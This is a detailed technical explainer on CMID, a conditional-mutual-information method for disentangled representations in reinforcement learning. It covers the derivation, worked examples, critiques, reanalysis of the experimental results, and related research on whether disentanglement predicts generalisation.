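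The two positions are correlated because the same pushes move both boats. This is a fork, and knowing the last push closes it. But the agent chose that push by looking at both boats, so the push is also a collider, and knowing it opens another path between them. Suppose the agent pushes right only when at least one boat is near the left bank. If it pushed right while the red boat was in the middle of its pond, the white boat must have been near the left bank and is probably still close by. Knowing past actions alone is therefore not enough to remove the correlation.

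The new path runs through the red boat's previous position, because the agent used that position to choose the push. Conditioning on the previous position closes the path: once it and the push are known, the white boat's position adds no information about where the red boat is now. Conditioning on the white boat's previous position instead would also close the path.

Dunion and colleagues make this argument for a whole episode and any number of factors, assuming a code in which each component depends on a single factor. For two components, they conclude that

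$$z^1_t \perp z^2_t \;\big|\; z^1_{0:t-1},\,a_{0:t-1},$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of" and $0{:}t-1$ covers every step from the start of the episode to the previous one. Conditioning on this full history would be unwieldy. With the 56 components they use and one number for the push, the input describing the history would have 5,700 entries after 100 steps. So they keep only the most recent step, and the conditioning set for component $n$ becomes

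$$c^n_t=(z^n_{t-1},\,a_{t-1}).$$

### One update, step by step

CMID is an auxiliary task. The experiments add it to the base algorithm SVEA, the augmentation method that Dunion and colleagues had also used with TED.

1. The program draws 128 transitions from the store of past experience. A transition consists of an image $o_{t-1}$, the action $a_{t-1}$ and the next image $o_t$. The base algorithm first makes its usual update from reward, which also adjusts the encoder.
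2. The encoder turns $o_t$ into the current code $z_t$. A slowly changing copy of the encoder turns $o_{t-1}$ into the previous code.
3. For each component $n$, the program forms the conditioning set $c^n_t$ and finds the five other transitions in the batch whose sets are closest to it.
4. It makes swapped codes that keep component $n$ from the original transition and take the other 55 components from a neighbour.
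5. A discriminator receives real and swapped codes, each with the original conditioning set, and learns to tell them apart.
6. The encoder then learns to make real codes look like swapped ones.

CMID uses one discriminator for all 56 components. For the $n$-th component, the discriminator receives the code, the action and a list of 56 numbers that are all zero except the $n$-th, which is that component's previous value. The neighbour search and the extra training increase the base algorithm's running time by 67% on average.

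### One swap with invented numbers

Dunion and colleagues gave cart A a long pole and cart B a short one. Suppose an encoder has learned separate components for colour (positive for blue), pole length (positive for long) and the cart's position, and the program is processing the colour component of transition 1.

| Transition | Previous colour | Previous push | Distance from 1 | Colour | Pole length | Position |
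|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | – | 0.91 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.86 | −0.75 | −0.62 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.81 | −0.08 |
| 7 | −0.90 | 0.20 | 1.80 | −0.91 | −0.77 | 0.33 |

The distance is the straight-line distance between two conditioning sets. For transition 2 it is $\sqrt{0.03^2+0.04^2}=0.05$. The five nearest neighbours are transitions 2 to 6, all with blue carts. Transition 7 has the same push but a green cart, so it is too far away to be one of the five.

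Swapping with transition 2 turns the real code (0.91, 0.80, −0.30) into (0.91, 0.79, 0.45), which describes a blue cart with a long pole in a different place. Swapping with transition 4 gives (0.91, −0.75, −0.62), a blue cart with a short pole. About 5% of blue carts have short poles, both before and after swapping among blue carts, so the discriminator cannot use the correlation between colour and pole length to recognise a swapped code. Swapping across the whole batch would raise that share to about half, which would let the discriminator detect the swaps.

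Learned components are continuous numbers, unlike Funke and colleagues' labels, so exact matches are rare and CMID uses near matches instead. The technique comes from *Neural Estimators for Conditional Mutual Information Using Nearest Neighbors Sampling* (Molavipour, Bassi and Skoglund, 2020). *Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information* (Runge, 2017) used an earlier version in a statistical test, and its experiments show why the number of neighbours matters. When Runge swapped values across all 1,000 samples, the test detected dependence where there was none, because the swaps had broken each variable's link to the conditioning variable. When he limited each swap to the nearest one to three samples, counting the original itself, so much of the real dependence remained that the test tended to miss it. Five to ten worked well for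 a wide range of sample sizes.

CMID's five neighbours are within that range, but Runge's tests compared two single variables, while CMID compares one component with 55 others. Molavipour and colleagues' convergence proof requires the number of neighbours to grow slightly faster than the square root of the sample size, so it does not cover CMID. In their experiments, however, they got good estimates with only two neighbours from 80,000 samples.

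### What the discriminator and the encoder minimise

Let $D$ be the discriminator's raw output, and let $\sigma(D)$ turn it into a probability that the code is real. Write $\tilde z^n_t$ for a code swapped around component $n$, and $N$ for the number of components. With the usual signs, the two losses are

$$L_D=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\log\sigma\big(D(z_t,c^n_t)\big)+\log\Big(1-\sigma\big(D(\tilde z^n_t,c^n_t)\big)\Big)\Big],$$

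$$L_A=-\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\Big(1-\sigma\big(D(z_t,c^n_t)\big)\Big).$$

The discriminator minimises $L_D$ by giving real codes a probability near 1 and swapped codes a probability near 0. The encoder minimises $L_A$ by changing the real codes so that the discriminator gives them a low probability. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much $L_A$ counts relative to reward. Dunion and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 for the cart task and 0.1 for their other tasks.

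The paper omits the minus signs from both losses but still says to minimise them. This would reverse the discriminator's labels, so that it gives real codes low probabilities and the encoder is trained to raise them. The two networks would still have opposing objectives, but the discriminator could lower its loss without limit by becoming more confident. The missing signs are probably a slip, because neither loss could be positive without them, and the sample training log in the published code, uoe-agents' *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentanglement*, lists 0.7837 for the discriminator and 0.6953 for the encoder. The encoder's loss is close to $\ln 2\approx0.693$, the value of $-\log(1-\sigma(D))$ when the discriminator cannot tell the codes apart and outputs a probability of 0.5.

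The link between this contest and CMI comes from a result that Molavipour and colleagues use. If real and swapped codes are equally common, the ideal discriminator's raw output is

$$D^*(z_t,c^n_t)=\log\frac{p(z_t,c^n_t)}{p(z^n_t,c^n_t)\,p(z^{-n}_t\mid c^n_t)},$$

where $z^{-n}_t$ stands for all components except $n$. The average of $D^*$ over real codes is exactly the CMI, so an encoder that lowers the output on real codes is lowering an estimate of the CMI. How good the estimate is depends on how close the discriminator is to ideal.

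Dunion and colleagues justify the objective differently, but their reasoning has a gap. They say that minimising the cross-entropy between the real and swapped distributions is the same as minimising the KL divergence, because the two differ only by an entropy that does not depend on the learned parameters. But that is the entropy of the codes, which depend on the encoder's parameters.

### Single frames and a slow copy of the encoder

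CMID's encoder processes each frame separately, while TED's receives a stack of three frames. With stacked frames, the code could include a component for speed, which directly affects the next position. Position and speed would then depend on each other for a reason that the conditioning set does not account for. The policy still needs information about speed, so it receives the codes of three successive frames.

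The slow copy in step 2 is a momentum encoder, which TED also uses. Its weights $\theta'$ follow the encoder's weights $\theta$ according to

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta'+(1-\tau)\theta,$$

so the closer $\tau$ is to 1, the more slowly the copy changes. Dunion and colleagues use it to make training more stable. CMID's loss does not adjust the copy directly, so the encoder has to change the current code, rather than the previous value that the discriminator compares it with. A slowly changing copy also keeps the nearest neighbours from changing abruptly between updates. The method can work without it, though less well.

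### When one factor affects another

The objections and calculations from here on are new, except where they name a source.

The argument about the boats fails if both are on the same pond and the red boat's wake moves the white one, because the red boat's previous position then affects both boats' current positions. The conditioning set for the white boat's component contains only that component's previous value and the push, so the two current positions remain dependent after conditioning. CMID would therefore penalize even a perfectly disentangled code.

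Dunion and colleagues' independence claim therefore holds only for a graph in which no factor affects another factor's next value. *Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, their group's overview, describes CMID as handling correlations between factors that are not causally related, and lists disentangling causally related factors as an open problem.

The cart task does not meet this condition. A pole's length affects how fast its angle changes, and a swinging pole pulls on its cart. Even the right code, with separate components for angle and length, would have some CMI between them, because knowing the length helps predict the new angle even when the previous angle and the push are known. The encoder could lower the penalty by encoding the pole's length less precisely, but the policy needs that information. Only the reward loss discourages this, so a high $\alpha$ could harm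 the policy.

Encoding single frames does not fully solve this problem either. It keeps speed out of the code, but how fast the cart and pole are moving still affects where they go next.

### A mixed component with no penalty

The paper shows that, under its assumptions, a disentangled code has zero CMI, but it does not show that a code with zero CMI is disentangled. In the regression that Funke and colleagues solved by hand, zero CMI almost determined the right code. With CMID's conditioning set, zero CMI can fail to determine it.

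Colour and pole length stay the same throughout an episode. Any component that depends only on these two factors is therefore constant as well, if the encoder measures them without error. Its previous value already fixes its current value, so the other components can add nothing, and

$$I(z^n_t;\,z^{-n}_t\mid z^n_{t-1},a_{t-1})=0.$$

This is true of a component that records only colour, and equally true of one that mixes colour with pole length.

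The penalties on the moving components, such as position, do not depend on whether colour and pole length are encoded separately. Each penalty measures how much all the other components together reveal about the moving one, and recoding those other components reversibly does not change how much information they contain. In the entangled code that TED's objective favours, one component records the cart's colour and another records whether the cart has its usual colour. Together they identify colour and pole length as well as two separate components would, so the total CMI penalty is the same for both codes. CMID's ideal objective therefore does not distinguish a disentangled code from this entangled one for colour and pole length, the two factors that the experimenters correlated.

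Imperfect swaps are unlikely to help. If some of the five neighbours have quite different previous values, CMID becomes more like an MI penalty. In the training data, colour is independent of whether the cart has its usual colour, but not of pole length. An MI penalty would therefore favour the entangled code.

### What measurement error changes

Real encoders make errors that CMID can use. A random alteration of the image, or a cart partly outside the frame, can change the measured colour from one moment to the next. If two components both use that measurement, they change together in a way that their previous values do not predict. The discriminator can detect this link, and the encoder is then trained to remove it. CMID uses the same altered images as its base algorithm, so such errors probably occur, but Dunion and colleagues did not test whether they explain the separation.

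The regression with height and foot length shows how this could work. Suppose the same person stays in view for a whole episode, and the sloppy tape measures both quantities afresh at each step, giving $x_1$ and $x_2$. Use the mirrored components

$$z^1=x_1+b\,x_2,\qquad z^2=b\,x_1+x_2,$$

so that $b$ measures the mixing. For someone who knows $k$ past values of $z^1$, the remaining covariance between the two current values is

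$$0.2\,b+\frac{N_e\,C}{kV+N_e},$$

with

$$V=1+b^2+1.6b,\qquad C=0.8(1+b^2)+2b,\qquad N_e=0.1(1+b^2).$$

Without measurement error, each component has variance $V$ and the two have covariance $C$. The error has variance $N_e$. The term $0.2b$ comes from errors that the two components share. The fraction is the correlation that remains between the true values after accounting for the past values. With a perfect tape and at least one past value, both terms are zero for every $b$, so the penalty cannot separate the factors.

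With the sloppy tape and one past value in the conditioning set, the plain regression code, which mixes the measurements with $b\approx0.17$, has a higher CMI (0.13 bits) than the separate code with $b=0$ (0.04 bits). The separate code's CMI is still above zero because a single noisy measurement does not determine the person's true height. The CMI reaches zero at a negative $b$ that depends on how much history the conditioning set includes.

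| Past values in the conditioning set | Value of $b$ at which CMI is zero |
|---|---|
| None (an MI penalty) | −0.43 |
| 1 (as in CMID) | −0.25 |
| 3 | −0.11 |
| 10 | −0.04 |
| Unlimited | 0 |

So conditioning on one step removes less than half of the distortion that an MI penalty causes, and the code still subtracts a quarter of the foot measurement from the height measurement. A more accurate tape does not remove this bias. As the error shrinks, the value for one past step approaches −0.27, while the penalty on every code approaches zero. The numbers would differ for the carts, which have two-valued factors and a nonlinear encoder.

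### One past step instead of the whole episode

A short history also leaves out older actions. Suppose the boats keep gliding after each push, so their speeds depend on earlier pushes as well as the latest one. Someone who knows the red boat's previous position and the last push can still learn about its speed from the white boat, since the same earlier pushes moved both. Conditioning on the full history closes this path because it includes those pushes, but conditioning on CMID's single step does not.

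Knowing the last action can also link the components through their older values, just as knowing the push linked the two boats. The policy uses three successive codes, so that action depended partly on the positions from the two steps before the previous one, which CMID's conditioning set does not include.

Adding more steps to the set would close more of these paths but make near matches harder to find. With one step, the program compares two numbers per transition in the cart task. With ten, it would compare twenty and still have only 128 transitions to choose from, so the neighbours would be less alike and the swaps less accurate. Dunion and colleagues expect that environments whose correlations extend over many time steps, such as those with background videos, may need a longer history. They leave how to use one efficiently to future work.

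## Conditional mutual information in reinforcement learning: what the CMID experiments found

In theory, CMID's objective can fail to distinguish between a code that separates colour and pole length and one that mixes them. But real encoders make errors, and a real discriminator only approximates the ideal one, so the method could work better in practice than the theory suggests. Dunion and colleagues trained agents with correlated colours and then changed the correlation.

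### Four tasks with two bodies each

Dunion and colleagues used the two carts and three other tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite: a two-legged walker has to walk, a robotic finger has to spin an object, and a one-legged hopper has to stand. In each task the agent controls one of two bodies, A or B. The bodies differ in details such as lengths or joint positions, so the best policy is different for each. As with the carts, A is blue and B is green in 95% of episodes.

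After training, the researchers either reversed the correlation or made colour random, so that each body was equally likely to be blue or green. They measured the zero-shot return and then continued training. Each result is an average over five seeds, with ten evaluation episodes per seed. Returns in these tasks can range from 0 to 1,000.

The baselines were CURL, DrQ, SVEA alone, and SVEA with TED. SVEA learns its value estimates from both original and altered images, so even SVEA alone had some protection against changes in appearance.

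### Returns immediately after the change

The table shows the zero-shot returns with their standard errors. CMID and TED are both added to SVEA.

| Task and colours at test | CMID | SVEA | TED | CURL | DrQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, reversed | 746 ± 78 | 233 ± 25 | 577 ± 152 | 262 ± 35 | 201 ± 21 |
| Cart, random | 879 ± 12 | 372 ± 21 | 667 ± 121 | 524 ± 84 | 522 ± 55 |
| Walker, reversed | 794 ± 36 | 461 ± 51 | 543 ± 115 | 286 ± 54 | 417 ± 32 |
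| Walker, random | 815 ± 30 | 652 ± 34 | 561 ± 69 | 606 ± 51 | 653 ± 26 |
| Finger, reversed | 940 ± 19 | 634 ± 123 | 755 ± 76 | 386 ± 142 | 843 ± 49 |
| Finger, random | 953 ± 16 | 680 ± 98 | 821 ± 60 | 562 ± 120 | 872 ± 30 |
| Hopper, reversed | 826 ± 16 | 686 ± 171 | 624 ± 167 | 306 ± 160 | 532 ± 183 |
| Hopper, random | 816 ± 37 | 527 ± 182 | 643 ± 171 | 343 ± 151 | 532 ± 150 |

CMID had the highest return in all eight rows. When training continued, some baselines caught up, but others never recovered.

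The paper's headline figure is a 77% average increase over SVEA. Recalculating from the returns shows that this is the mean of eight relative gains, which vary widely.

| CMID's gain | Cart | Walker | Finger | Hopper | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over SVEA, reversed | 220% | 72% | 48% | 20% | 90% |
| Over SVEA, random | 137% | 25% | 40% | 55% | 64% |
| Over the best baseline, reversed | 29% | 46% | 11% | 20% | 27% |
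| Over the best baseline, random | 32% | 25% | 9% | 27% | 23% |

Much of CMID's 77% average gain over SVEA comes from the cart task. Without that task, the average gain is 43%. The best baseline is TED in four of the eight rows, DrQ in three and SVEA in one. CMID's average gain over the best baseline in each row is 25%.

With only five seeds, some of these gains could be due to chance. CMID's lead over SVEA is more than twice the standard error of the difference in six of the eight rows, all but the two hopper tests. Its lead over the best baseline is more than twice the standard error in only three (both walker tests and the finger with random colours). On the cart with reversed colours, CMID is 169 points ahead of TED, and the standard error of that difference is 171. The evidence that CMID improves on SVEA is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence that it improves on the best baseline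 is weaker and rests partly on CMID scoring highest in every row.

### TED when a shortcut stops working

Dunion and colleagues included TED to show that methods that assume independent factors fail when the factors are strongly correlated. TED did worse than CMID throughout, but it did better than SVEA in six of the eight rows, with an average gain of 35%, so an auxiliary task can help under a correlation shift even when its assumptions are false.

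TED's results also varied widely. On the cart with reversed colours, it averaged 577 with a standard error of 152 over five seeds, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 340. TED probably worked well on some seeds and badly on others.

On the walker, TED's return was low but similar with random colours (561) and reversed colours (543). An agent that relied heavily on colour would have lost much more when the colours were reversed, so TED seems to have learned a mediocre way of walking rather than a good one that failed when the colours changed.

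The comparison may also understate how well TED can perform. TED works best with a different loss weight for each task. Dunion and colleagues tuned the learning rate and CMID's settings by grid search, but they do not report how they chose TED's weight for the new tasks.

### Better training or less reliance on colour

CMID also outperformed SVEA during training, before any colours changed. Its higher return after the change might therefore have come from the agent relying less on colour or from it having learned the task better.

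The published returns allow a rough estimate of how much each contributed. Let $p$ be the share of episodes in which the body has its usual colour. The average return is then

$$J(p)=p\,J_{\text{usual}}+(1-p)\,J_{\text{unusual}}.$$

The share is 0.95 in training, 0.5 with random colours and 0.05 after a reversal. Because 0.5 is halfway between the other two,

$$J(0.95)=2J(0.5)-J(0.05).$$

This estimate assumes that the agents in the two tests were equally good. For SVEA on the cart, it gives a training return of about 510, with a standard error of about 50. Even if SVEA had lost nothing when the colours were reversed, it would still have been 236 points behind CMID, almost half of the actual 513-point gap.

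The paper's results for each combination of cart and colour fit this estimate. SVEA had trouble learning a good policy for any of the four, although its returns were lowest for the two rare ones.

CMID's cart agent did not ignore colour either. Its return was 133 points lower with reversed colours than with random ones, about the same as SVEA's drop of 138. As a share of the return, CMID's drop was much smaller, 15% against 37%. (The formula puts CMID's training return on the cart at 1,012, which is above the maximum and shows how noisy these estimates are.)

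The walker task provides better evidence that CMID reduces reliance on colour. The estimated training returns are almost equal, 844 for SVEA and 837 for CMID, with standard errors of about 85 and 70. After the reversal, SVEA's return fell by about 383 points and CMID's by about 44, so nearly all of CMID's advantage seems to come from its smaller drop.

CMID's advantage on the finger task looks more like a result of better learning, since SVEA's estimated drop of 92 points is less than a third of its 306-point deficit. However, the standard error of the estimated drop is over 200 points. The hopper results are too noisy for this kind of analysis. SVEA did better there with reversed colours than with random ones, which reliance on colour cannot explain, and some of its runs probably never learned to stand.

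Better training and robustness are partly linked, because an agent has to handle the rare combinations well to get a high training return, and these combinations become common when the correlation reverses. CMID may help because a representation with a separate component for pole length makes the rare cases easier to learn. It may also help for reasons unrelated to disentanglement, such as giving the encoder an extra training signal. Higher returns alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

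### Changing one part of CMID at a time

Dunion and colleagues tested the parts of CMID separately, always on the cart with reversed colours. They published these results as graphs.

They first removed the conditioning set, which turns CMID into a penalty on ordinary mutual information (MI). This version did worse both in training and after the reversal. That result is the most direct support for the central claim that correlated factors call for a conditional penalty. It also counts against the idea that any loss discouraging overlap between components would work as well.

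Dunion and colleagues then adapted the method of Funke and colleagues to reinforcement learning, with the true factors as labels. This version also did worse than CMID, which is odd because access to the true factors should make disentanglement easier. They attribute the result to the added complexity of using the true factors and training the classifiers. Another possibility is that the version with labels separated the factors better but learned a worse policy, in which case separation is not what makes CMID work. Measuring disentanglement in both methods would have helped to settle this.

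Longer histories of two and three time steps slowed learning. The scarcity of near matches seems to have outweighed the benefit of conditioning on more of the past. Dunion and colleagues conclude that one step is enough to break the strongest correlation.

The agent performed worse when the weight of CMID's loss was too low or too high. With a weight below 0.5, it did worse both in training and after the reversal, which the researchers attributed to the rare cases becoming harder to learn. With a higher weight, it had more trouble learning a good policy. This could be because the penalty also discourages the encoder from recording pole length precisely, but the experiment does not identify the cause.

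All of these comparisons come from the task where better learning accounts for a large part of CMID's advantage. Repeating them on the walker would give better evidence of reliance on colour.

The 67% longer running time is another drawback. Using fewer neighbours or a shorter code would reduce it. Dunion and colleagues did not test whether SVEA would do better with the same additional computing time.

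### Stronger correlations, grey images and new colours

The researchers also varied the strength of the correlation on the cart. As it increased, SVEA did steadily worse after a reversal, while CMID continued to do well until the usual colours appeared in 99% of training episodes. At 99%, CMID's return also fell but stayed clearly higher than SVEA's.

At 99%, one episode in a hundred still breaks the colour rule, so these experiments do not show what CMID would do without any counterexamples.

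The results also held when the researchers converted every image to greyscale. This is a modest extension, because blue and green usually become different shades of grey, so the agent could probably still use brightness as a shortcut instead of colour.

In a separate test on the cart, Dunion and colleagues used 216 unseen colours, evenly spaced over the possible mixtures of red, green and blue. They tested the agents as they were at the end of training, before the correlation changed.

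| Return with unseen colours | SVEA | CMID |
|---|---|---|
| Worst colour | 166 ± 14 | 379 ± 70 |
| Average | 220 ± 27 | 692 ± 166 |
| Best colour | 589 ± 87 | 834 ± 106 |

(The paper does not specify whether the ± figures in this table are standard errors.)

CMID's average is more than three times SVEA's, but most of this gap existed before the new colours appeared. With blue and green assigned at random, SVEA scored 372 and CMID 879. With unseen colours, SVEA lost about 151 points and CMID about 187, which was a smaller share of its return. CMID still lost more than half of its return on its worst colour, which suggests that the rest of the code, or the policy, remained sensitive to colour.

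### What the saliency maps can show

Dunion and colleagues assessed disentanglement with saliency maps rather than a score, because the existing scores assumed independent factors. The maps highlight the pixels that most affect each component of the code. They were made with integrated gradients, a method that gradually changes a black image into the real one and adds up how strongly the component responds to each pixel along the way. Single components of SVEA's code responded to many parts of the image, while some components of CMID's code responded mainly to the pole. The researchers interpret these as recording the pole's length.

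A saliency map shows which pixels influence a component, but not which property of the object the component encodes. Pixels along an object can reveal both its length and its colour, so a component that responds to them might encode either property or a mixture. The maps are therefore poor evidence on whether CMID separated the two factors correlated in the experiment.

More generally, newer research by Bilodeau and colleagues found that the technique behind such maps can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. Dunion and Albrecht (2024) cited this research in *Multi-view Disentanglement for Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Cameras*, where they used the same technique but presented their own maps only "for completeness".

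Better measurements are now possible because Almudévar and Ortega have proposed two scores for correlated factors, minimality and sufficiency. *Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* had listed the lack of such a score as an open problem. Both scores need the true factors, which the simulator can supply. Researchers can estimate the mutual information from samples, as *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does with a nearest-neighbour method.

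Another option is to disable components and measure the effect on behaviour. *DR2* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) set randomly chosen components to zero in agents that had already learned the finger task with CURL, DrQ-v2 or a third method. In many cases, this increased the agent's return. If CMID puts colour in its own component, disabling that component should make the agent less sensitive to a reversal without damaging its control of the cart. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on CMID.

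### Later work and the missing replication

A search in December 2026 found no independent replication of the CMID results and no later paper that used CMID as a baseline. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the method, but the evidence for its performance still comes from its authors. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* uses Funke and colleagues' method, which needs labels, as a baseline, but that work is outside reinforcement learning.

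The original experiments also cover only one kind of correlation, between a body's colour and its shape, and only in simulation. Dunion and colleagues name background videos and camera angles as harder cases for future work. Other researchers have since studied changing backgrounds, but with different methods.

*DEAR* (Pore, Muradore and Dall'Alba, 2024) divides the representation into one part for the robot and one for its surroundings. It gives the encoder a mask that marks the robot's pixels and trains the two parts to point in unrelated directions. In tasks with a new background in every episode, DEAR was at least 25% more sample-efficient than SEAR, an earlier method that also uses masks. The paper compares DEAR with TED but not with CMID. Because the backgrounds were random, the agent had no shortcut to learn, so the experiments tested distraction rather than a correlation shift.

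SVEA is still used as a baseline. *VIGOR* (2026) compares a new method with SVEA and seven others on control and robot-arm tasks, under seven kinds of visual distraction. Neither CMID nor TED is among the eight, and none of the distractions changes what a known colour means.

Work by Sun and colleagues may help explain why CMID improves training. Their method pushes the correlation between different components towards zero without conditioning on anything, and learns which components to emphasise. On 26 Atari games with no planted correlation, it scored 0.74 on average, compared with 0.70 for the best of the other methods, on a scale where random play is 0 and a human player is 1. Reducing correlation between components may therefore help ordinary learning too, although the emphasis on useful components could also account for the gain. In CMID's ablation, the unconditional penalty did worse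 than the conditional one, so a general benefit from reducing correlation cannot fully explain the cart results.

Dunion and Albrecht later tried a different kind of separation, between what all cameras show and what only one shows. Their agent has one encoder for the shared code and another for the private code. An auxiliary task makes the shared codes from different cameras similar at the same moment, and makes shared and private codes different. At each update, the policy receives the shared code from one randomly chosen camera and a private code that may come from another, so it cannot learn to depend on having every camera.

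Dunion and Albrecht tested their method on six simulated robot-arm tasks, training with two or three cameras. In many of the tasks, the agent could then succeed using any one of those cameras, including some that the base algorithm could not learn from alone. Choosing cameras at random without the auxiliary task was not enough to learn a harder task, guiding a ball into a goal. The representation shared across cameras can still mix colour with size, because every camera shows both. Dunion and Albrecht did not combine the method with CMID, and they leave separating individual features to future work.

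Tests on physical robots have used representation methods other than CMID. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* trains a robot policy to predict a future representation that does not depend on the scene's appearance. In simulation, it had the highest average success rate among comparable methods when the camera, lighting, background or sensor noise changed. The researchers also tried it on a real robot. The method does not give each factor its own component, so the results do not show whether CMID's kind of separation would work outside a simulator.

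## A robot finger and 11,520 policies: does disentanglement predict generalisation?

Dunion and colleagues did not score the disentanglement of CMID's codes, so their results don't show whether agents with more disentangled codes generalise better. Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues measured disentanglement and generalisation for 240 encoders and 11,520 policies in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (2021). ("OOD" means out of distribution, or unlike the training data.) Agents with more disentangled codes did slightly better in some tests, but apparently only because those codes also held more accurate information about the scene.

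### The finger, the cube and the encoders

The robot is a finger with three joints above a bowl-shaped arena containing a cube. In the reaching task, the finger has to touch the cube, which stays fixed. In the pushing task, it has to move the cube to a target position. Learning to push takes about ten times as much computing as learning to reach. Seven factors determine each image: the three joint angles, the two coordinates of the cube's position, its rotation and its colour. Some of these factors are correlated because the finger cannot pass through the cube or the floor.

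Träuble and colleagues trained the encoders on simulated images and then froze them. Half were β-VAEs trained on single images, and the other half were trained on pairs of images with the method of Locatello, Poole and colleagues. The encoders varied widely in how disentangled they were. In *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the images, 29% of the encoders trained on pairs had almost perfect DCI scores, above 0.99. Encoders trained on single images scored lower.

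Each policy received the ten numbers of the code, the finger's true joint angles and speeds, and, in the pushing task, the target position. It needed the code only for the cube's position and rotation. The researchers trained 20 reaching policies on each of the 240 encoders and 10 pushing policies on each of 96 encoders. They repeated all 5,760 runs with a penalty on the policy's first layer. Almost every policy learned its task.

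### Colours new to the policy, colours new to the encoder

The cube could have any of twelve colours. The encoders trained on eight of them, and the policies on four of those eight, with one chosen at random for each episode. Of the other eight colours, four appeared only in the encoders' training and four appeared in neither.

If a policy fails on a colour that its encoder was trained on, the problem lies in the policy, because the code should still describe the scene correctly. The code itself may be wrong when the encoder was not trained on the colour. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (Dittadi, 2023) shows examples in which encoders with perfectly disentangled codes got the cube's rotation wrong because they had not been trained on its colour.

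*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) separates these two problems in another way. On images with unfamiliar factor values, encoders trained to disentangle predicted the factors no better than other models. When the researchers replaced the learned code with an artificial one that separated the factors correctly on the test images too, the predictions were almost perfect. A disentangled code may therefore generalise very well, but an encoder that disentangles its training images won't necessarily disentangle new ones.

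### Comparing encoders with equally accurate codes

Träuble and colleagues found a weak link between disentanglement and success on colours new to the policy. They suspected that the link was explained by how accurately the encoder captures the scene, since more accurate encoders also tend to have higher disentanglement scores. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) had already noted that some disentanglement scores might partly measure informativeness, meaning how much information a code contains about the factors.

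To measure informativeness, the researchers trained a small network on each encoder's codes to predict the true factors. It had the same architecture as the policies and learned from 10,000 labelled examples. For each encoder, they then found the five others with the closest prediction accuracy, averaged the success of the policies trained on those five, and subtracted this average from the encoder's own result. The difference shows whether the encoder's policies did better or worse than its prediction accuracy would suggest.

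An invented example with six encoders shows what this does. Here the comparison group is simply the three encoders with the same reader accuracy.

| Encoder | Reader accuracy | Disentanglement | Success | Group average | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.70 | +0.01 |
| B | 80% | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.70 | −0.02 |
| C | 80% | 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.70 | +0.01 |
| D | 95% | 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.90 | +0.01 |
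| E | 95% | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.90 | −0.02 |
| F | 95% | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.90 | +0.01 |

More disentangled encoders do no better than less disentangled ones whose codes are equally accurate. Disentanglement and success have a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 means that both measures put the encoders in the same order. But disentanglement has zero correlation with the part of success that the accuracy of the codes doesn't explain.

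The real correlations were much weaker to begin with. The table shows them at the end of training, for reaching policies trained without the first-layer penalty and tested on colours they had not seen.

| Disentanglement score | Correlation with success | After matching on reader accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DCI | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Mutual information gap | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| SAP | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Modularity | −0.30 | −0.28 |

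The mutual information gap and SAP both compare the component that is most informative about a factor with the second most informative. Modularity measures whether each component holds information about only one factor. Its negative correlation is probably weak evidence about disentanglement, because Dittadi and colleagues had found that SAP and modularity did not capture disentanglement on these images.

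Policies did not learn faster from more disentangled codes either. After 20,000 of the 400,000 training steps, the correlation between DCI and success on the new colours was 0.31 before matching and −0.11 after it. The pushing results were similar. On colours new to the encoder, disentanglement had no significant correlation with success in either task, even before matching.

### What did predict success

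The best predictor was the reader's accuracy under the same change the policy would face. For colours new to the encoder, the researchers trained the reader on familiar colours and tested it on the new ones, excluding its colour predictions from the score. This score had a correlation of 0.80 with the reaching policies' success. The reader's accuracy on familiar colours did not help predict success, with a correlation of −0.17.

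Most of the predictive power came from the cube's position and rotation, which the policy had to get from the code. The test also takes little computing. Training a reaching policy takes about 1,000 times as much as training a reader, so a developer can test many encoders this way and train policies only on the best.

Adding noise to the images during encoder training also helped with colours the encoder had not been trained on. The noise combined fine speckle with large blurry patches of light and dark. Dittadi and colleagues had found that it made no difference for colours in the training data, presumably because the encoder's output was already reliable.

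The first-layer penalty was meant to help policies take advantage of disentanglement. It adds the absolute values of the first layer's weights to the loss, which pushes unneeded weights towards zero. If colour has its own component, the policy can ignore colour by removing only the weights on that component. The penalty improved success on new colours, but it reduced training reward negligibly in reaching and considerably in pushing. The improvement had no clear link with how disentangled the code was.

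### A sphere and a real robot

The researchers also tested 960 of the reaching policies with a sphere in place of the cube. Neither the encoders nor the policies had been trained on any shape but the cube. With the colours from policy training, every policy brought the finger within 5 cm of the sphere on average, and the finger covered about 95% of the possible distance. With colours new to the encoder, almost 70% of the policies came within 5 cm.

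Dittadi and colleagues then ran 960 reaching policies on the physical robot with a red cube and no further training. Many did well, and the best predictors of their performance included success on new colours in simulation and the reader's accuracy on real images. Encoder noise helped here too, but they had designed its blurry patches to resemble the lighting in real images, so these encoders had already trained on images somewhat like the real ones.

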